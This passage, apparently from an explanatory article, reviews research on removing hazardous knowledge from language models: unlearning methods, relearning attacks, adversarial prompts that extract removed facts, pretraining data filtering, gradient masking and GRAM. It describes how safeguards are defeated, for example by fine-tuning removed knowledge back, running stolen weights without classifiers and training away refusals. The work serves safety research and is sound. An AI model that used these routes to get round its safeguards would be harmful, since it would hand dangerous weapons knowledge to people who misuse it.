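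Suppose the model can infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings from either their shared father, Arthur, or their shared mother, Molly. Its confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.8 that he is Ginny's, 0.9 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that she is Ginny's. Removing all four facts removes a total confidence of 3.3. Removing only the two facts about Ginny removes 1.5 and still blocks both inferences.

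The next table gives results for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 after removal by NPO with a retain loss. The forgetting score is 0 if the model is as confident as before in the supporting chains, and 1 if every chain is broken. The other columns show the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer did not change, and its accuracy on a general reasoning test (0.814 before removal).

| Facts removed | Forgetting score | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning |
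|---|---|---|---|
| The target facts only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| The targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| The targets and the cheapest set that breaks the chains | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |

Removing every supporting fact worked almost perfectly but ruined the model's knowledge of nearby facts. The compromise kept most of that knowledge but left many chains of supporting facts usable. It did better on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, where it had a forgetting score of 0.883 and left 89.1% of nearby facts unchanged. But Qwen's average forgetting score across five removal methods fell from 0.99 with 50 target facts to 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search may have missed more of the supporting chains for the extra targets.

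A procedure for making a weapon is harder to deduce from other facts than a family relation is. Two short facts can establish with certainty that two people are siblings, but getting from a chemistry textbook to a working procedure takes more than two steps. The model would have to choose among many possibilities and fill in details that ordinary sources leave out. However, the facts that support such a procedure include much of ordinary science, which a developer cannot remove.

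### Whether extra effort is enough

Defenders of removal can argue that even if reconstruction is possible, making it difficult still reduces risk. A direct answer gives a novice a complete procedure, whereas a novice rebuilding it from general science has to know which questions to ask, put the answers together and notice when one is wrong.

If a procedure has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, it gets all ten right with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. An expert might spot and correct the mistakes, but a novice probably could not. Real steps are not independent and some errors are harmless, so the figure is only an illustration.

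The weakness of this reply is that the protection shrinks as models improve at scientific reasoning, even if removal works as well as before. In the same calculation, if a better model gets each step right with probability 0.99, the chance of a fully correct procedure rises to about 90%. The protection also shrinks if the user can let the model look up missing details or test its ideas.

Other safeguards can restore some of the difficulty. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that adding a safeguard to models trained on data with hazardous texts filtered out made them more resistant to prompt-based attacks. A company that hosts its own model can also watch for a series of questions that together point to a weapon, even if each looks harmless.

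How much protection removal gives depends on the user's skill. A trained virologist may need little help from the model and could fill many of the gaps that removal leaves. A beginner may fail in the laboratory even with correct instructions. Removal should matter most for people between the two, who could follow a good procedure but not work one out or recognise a bad one. Benchmarks like WMDP and the automatic harmfulness scores do not measure how many of those people a removal method would stop. Measuring that would require trials in which people of different skill levels attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the removed knowledge.

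## Whether removed knowledge comes back, and the case for never teaching it

How long a removal lasts depends on what people can do to the model afterwards. A feature clamp protects a model only when its developer serves it. Removal by fine-tuning remains when the weights are copied, but further training may undo it. Even a company that keeps its weights private has to recheck its clamp if it lets customers fine-tune the model, because that training can change the activations the clamp monitors.

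*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless further training brought back material that had been removed with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. Many organisations adapt open-weight models to their own documents, so they could undo a removal without meaning to. A company can fix a failed safeguard on its own servers, but it cannot recall the copies of a model it has published.

### Retraining on some of the facts

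Retraining an altered model on the removed subject is an ambiguous test of whether the removal lasts because, as Feng and colleagues objected, the retraining may teach the model the answers again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They collected facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and removed all of them from a model. They then retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the rest.

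Suppose a model can no longer recall several hundred dates, including 1948, the year the World Health Organization was founded. A tester retrains it on the other dates, none of which would help it guess 1948. If the model can then say when the World Health Organization was founded, it did not learn the answer from the retraining. The date must still have been in the weights, and the retraining undid whatever was blocking it.

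Deeb and Roger also give a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Somebody who examined the altered weights would then learn nothing about whether the answer was 1948 or 1949. Retraining can show that a method fails this standard but cannot prove that it meets it, since a different attack might still recover the fact.

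They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 facts or questions and tested it on another 157. They measured the result as

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the altered model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on historical dates, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Those figures come from removals that lowered the model's general accuracy by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that general accuracy fell to 25%, retraining recovered most of the dates.

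Most of the information had survived, although the recovery rate is slightly inflated because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions and the altered one 52.8%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the altered model would have regained only 79% of the original's accuracy above chance.

The result was different for random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. That is close to guessing, since a model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. Facts added by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from the original training. The TOFU benchmark also adds its fictitious authors by fine-tuning, so success on TOFU may overstate how well a method would remove virology a model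 learned from thousands of documents.

To check that their test could detect hidden knowledge, they taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. The knowledge had to still be there, because the layers that stored it hadn't changed. Unlearning reduced accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

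The test could miss facts that a method had hidden separately, each in a different part of the model. It also needs independent facts, so it does not work well for skills such as coding. Planning a weapon involves skills as well as facts. Some later methods, including LOCUS, have slowed recovery, but every altered model that researchers retrained on the removed subject regained some of what it had lost.

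### Newer evidence

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether prompts alone could recover removed facts. The researchers taught the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 about TOFU's 200 fictitious authors, then used RMU, NPO and two NPO variants to remove its knowledge of two of them. On a standard 0-to-1 measure of forgetting, NPO and its variants scored above 0.91 and RMU scored 0.765.

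A second model then wrote adversarial prompts, and a third scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. The altered models leaked in 72.8% to 84.3% of cases, compared with 87.5% for the model before removal. Questions translated into seven other languages, without adversarial wording, produced leaks in 2.95% of cases, although the researchers measured those leaks differently.

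The high figures probably overstate how much the models retained. When a person checked ten of the responses, the automatic judgement was wrong about three, including two plausible but false answers it had counted as leaks. Some facts were also easy to guess. In the paper's example of a perfect recovery, the model's output states that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model never trained on this author might well give the same answer. Gupta and colleagues compared the altered models with the model before removal, but a comparison with a model never trained on the two authors would have shown how many "leaks" were guesses.

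An Anthropic study from November 2026 gives stronger evidence because the researchers looked inside the models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests of 23 unlearned models on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Some of the models scored close to 25% when picking a letter. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

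The researchers found that the methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. Some disrupted the model's processing whenever the text was about cybersecurity, and these did best on the usual multiple-choice test. Others, including gradient ascent and NPO, let the answer form in the earlier layers and suppressed it just before the output. Reversing the disruption caused by two of the methods, one of them RMU's predecessor CUT, raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. This fits Arditi and Chughtai's earlier finding that RMU works largely by adding noise. The other nine models may have lost more of the knowledge, or may still contain it in a form that this test could not detect.

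*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also recovered removed facts without giving the models any new knowledge. For most of the models tested, recovery was higher on questions that required several linked facts than on simple ones. A test with only simple questions would therefore miss much of the remaining knowledge.

Ordinary forgetting can leave traces too. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on one fact after another until it could no longer answer questions about some of the earlier ones. When the model had learned those facts from repeated statements, it still gave them a higher probability than before it learned them, keeping about 69% of the original gain in log-probability.

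According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), developers also lack a standard benchmark for testing whether removed knowledge stays removed when an attacker has the weights and adapts the attack to the removal method.

### Why the knowledge survives

Nobody can read the weights of a large language model well enough to see what has happened to a removed fact. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) therefore studied two-layer networks, which they could read in full. Each network learned to recognise when a logical formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)" was true. Each bracketed clause stood for one concept, and the researchers could see in the weights which neurons detected it.

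A network can stop detecting a concept that its weights still contain. Suppose a neuron detects the clause "A and B and C and D" by giving each input a weight of 1 and becoming active when the total exceeds 3.5. All four inputs together give 4, so the neuron becomes active. If unlearning lowers each weight to 0.85, the total is only 3.4 and the neuron stays inactive. The network now fails every test on that clause, but the four weights are still equal, and raising each one to 0.88 brings the concept back.

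Two of the three methods that Kodama and colleagues tested, gradient ascent and task vectors, left the weights similar to how they were before removal. The task vectors method trains a copy of the network further on the concept, then moves the original network's weights in the opposite direction. The researchers compared the weights before and after removal with a measure that is 0 if the pattern is the same and 1 if it is unrelated. The average difference was at most 0.002 for gradient ascent and 0.017 for task vectors, although neither network could still detect the removed clause.

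The third method, distillation, trains a separate network to imitate the original, using only data without the removed concept. The next table shows the median number of passes through the training data that each altered network needed before it detected the removed clause 80% of the time. The medians include only runs that recovered within 60 passes.

| Method | Trained on the removed clause | Trained only on other clauses | Runs that never recovered from other clauses |
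|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 | 54% |
| Task vectors | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 17 | – | 100% |

Training on other clauses often restored the removed one, even though it never appeared in the data. Kodama and colleagues found that this training moved the weights almost exactly along the same line as the removal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the alignment was usually above 0.95, while a random direction among four weights would average about 0.42. They suggest that the network uses some features for several concepts, so strengthening the remaining concepts also restores the missing one.

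The distilled networks did not recover in this way. They failed to recover within 60 passes even when the training data covered every clause, including the removed one. But they relearned the removed clause in 17 passes when they trained on it alone, so a network that lacks a concept can still learn it quickly from the right data.

Language models are far more complicated than these networks, so the experiment shows how knowledge could survive removal but doesn't establish that it survives this way in language models. The findings are consistent with results from larger models, including the partial return of harmful answers after pruning.

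### Leaving the dangerous text out

These results support the view that developers should filter dangerous documents out of the training data instead of trying to remove the knowledge afterwards. A removal method has to undo changes spread across billions of weights without damaging everything else that uses them. If the documents were filtered out, later training would have to teach the model the subject, which should take much more data than reviving something it had already learned.

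*Deep Ignorance* tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Its training data filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a list that a language model compiled from papers related to bioweapons. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the training data, are kept. The second stage passes the rest to a small classifier, which predicts whether each document is hazardous or only shares some vocabulary with hazardous text. Running the classifier would add only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

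The researchers trained one model with a stricter filter that dropped every document the word list had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main training stage and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. A second model used the same strict filter in the main stage but added the classifier in the final stage, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96%. The researchers replaced the removed documents with other text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

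They found no loss of general ability outside biology, measured by MMLU without its biology-related subjects and by tests of common sense and reading, but these results don't rule out a loss of useful biology knowledge. A filter that drops every paper with two suspicious words will also drop many ordinary medical papers. Even the classifier flags many harmless documents. At the setting where it catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Data Filtering*).

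*Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method similar to RMU that trains the model to make its activations on hazardous text perpendicular to the original ones. Before any tampering, neither approach was clearly better. Circuit breaking lowered accuracy more on multiple-choice questions, but filtering lowered it more, down to chance, when the model had to score each answer without seeing the alternatives.

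The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on biology papers related to weapons. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the models altered after training. Harmless training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is a large advantage for an open-weight model, since many people will fine-tune it for purposes unrelated to weapons.

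But 10,000 steps is not much training, since the 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the 550 billion that the models originally trained on. Filtering makes recovery much harder than other methods do. Still, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing this filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text and knew how to fine-tune a model.

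The researchers also tried teaching their models false information about dangerous biology, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. They found no convincing evidence that this worked better than filtering alone, and the false information often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the false documents helped the models spot patterns in the test.

### When the user supplies the information

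A model that has never learned a dangerous fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions about biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models did well. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the answer in the prompt, because the method disrupts how they process the subject.

Combining the two helped, but no model resisted someone who both fine-tuned it and supplied the information. This matters more now that many models can search the web. A person who can find a document with a search tool could also read it without the model, so the model might help mainly by explaining and connecting what it finds. The tests used questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract, so they provide little evidence of how much such explanations would help.

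This weakness can be useful to a company that hosts its model. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the company could train one filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. A vetted virologist would get expert help from the same model the public uses, and the company could withdraw that access at any time.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filtering fails if the developer misses some dangerous documents, because the model still learns from them. Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking, which tolerates such mistakes. It sets aside a small part of each layer for the dangerous subject before training begins. In their main experiment, this part was 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons and one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different tokens.

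The developer sorts the training text into three groups. On text that is clearly about the dangerous subject, the model uses all its weights, but only the reserved ones, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, can change:

$$\theta_{\text{forget}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{forget}} - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{forget}}}\mathcal{L}, \qquad \theta_{\text{retain}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{retain}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\eta$ is the step size. On clearly harmless text, training sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. On everything else, including dangerous text that the developer failed to recognise, training proceeds as usual. After training, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero permanently.

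The method tolerates documents that were missed in labelling because the reserved weights soon become the part of the model that handles the subject best. When the model trains on an unlabelled virology paper, it already uses those weights to process the text, so most of what it learns goes there too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by treating Spanish as the dangerous subject in a model trained on English and Spanish stories. It was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the remaining model's Spanish was about as good as what an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as much text. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

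They then tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, the model had less biology knowledge than models trained on filtered text, but training took about 5% to 6% more computation to reach that level. The next table shows how much biology text each model needed before it predicted biology articles as well as a model with no removal.

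| Method | Biology tokens needed for full recovery |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so recovery from selective gradient masking took about two-thirds of that amount, while recovery from RMU took about a tenth. This is good evidence that selective gradient masking had removed most of the knowledge. However, the model was tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well it predicted text, because such a small model would not give meaningful results on WMDP. They also expect that the model could still use dangerous information given in a prompt.

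Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* tests a later version of the idea on larger models. The method, GRAM, was developed with the company AE Studio and adds a separate group of neurons to every layer for each dangerous subject. With four subjects, the developer can switch each group on or off and get 16 versions of the model from a single training run. Filtering the training data would need a separate run for each version, which is far too expensive for a leading model.

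In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and the gap between models with and without the group grew with model size. GRAM also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did. These tests again measured only text prediction. Anthropic adds that some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

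### Protein models and the price of recovery

The same question arises for protein models. They help biologists predict how a mutation will affect a protein, but they could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Their developers usually publish the weights and rely on filtering the training data for safety. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, note that the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out large amounts of viral data.

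To measure the effect of such filtering, they trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others on data without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral protein sequences but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. The gap on viral proteins was wider in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for predicting the effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On non-viral proteins, both versions improved about equally with size.

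Fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. The computation needed to restore sequence prediction rose steeply with model size, from less than 0.04 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations) in the two smallest models to between 14 and 24 in the largest. Even for the largest model, renting the computing would cost only $47 to $79. Recovery took at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the roughly 315 billion each model had originally trained on.

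Both this finding and the one in *Deep Ignorance* are right, because the studies mostly differ in what they count as durable. *Deep Ignorance* found filtering much stronger than other safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues found it weak relative to the budget of someone who wants the ability back. Restoring the ability should cost more in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle in much larger ones. However, their largest model has only 3 billion parameters, and they trained each version only once.

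The data may be harder to get than the computing power. Most viral protein sequences are public, so the estimate does not include finding them. Practical knowledge about weapons may be scarcer, and someone who lacked it could not teach it to a model. The protein results are encouraging because leaving out some viral families mostly affected the model's performance on those families, and the model did not readily fill the gap from what it had learned about others. Restricting access to the most sensitive data, in addition to filtering it out of training, might therefore give better protection than filtering alone.

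### What developers do

Filtering is already common. Shilov and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic among the companies that have reported using it. But *Deep Ignorance* found in 2025 that none of the leading developers had said exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result, so outsiders cannot tell whether these filters resemble the ones in the published experiments.

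Anthropic says it has tested filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. It says its current safeguards are training models to refuse harmful requests and using classifiers to screen their inputs and outputs, and it acknowledges that neither changes what the model knows. It has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is unsure whether it ever will.

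Anthropic's latest releases follow the same approach. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two as one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is open to the general public and has strong protections for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This resembles the two levels of access that Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, but Anthropic offers them without needing to remove the knowledge from either version.

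This is a reasonable choice for a company that keeps its weights private. It can monitor use, update the classifiers when someone finds a way around them, and avoid the side effects of unlearning. But the protection works only while the company controls the weights. Anyone who stole them could get at the dangerous knowledge by running the model without the classifiers and training away the refusals.
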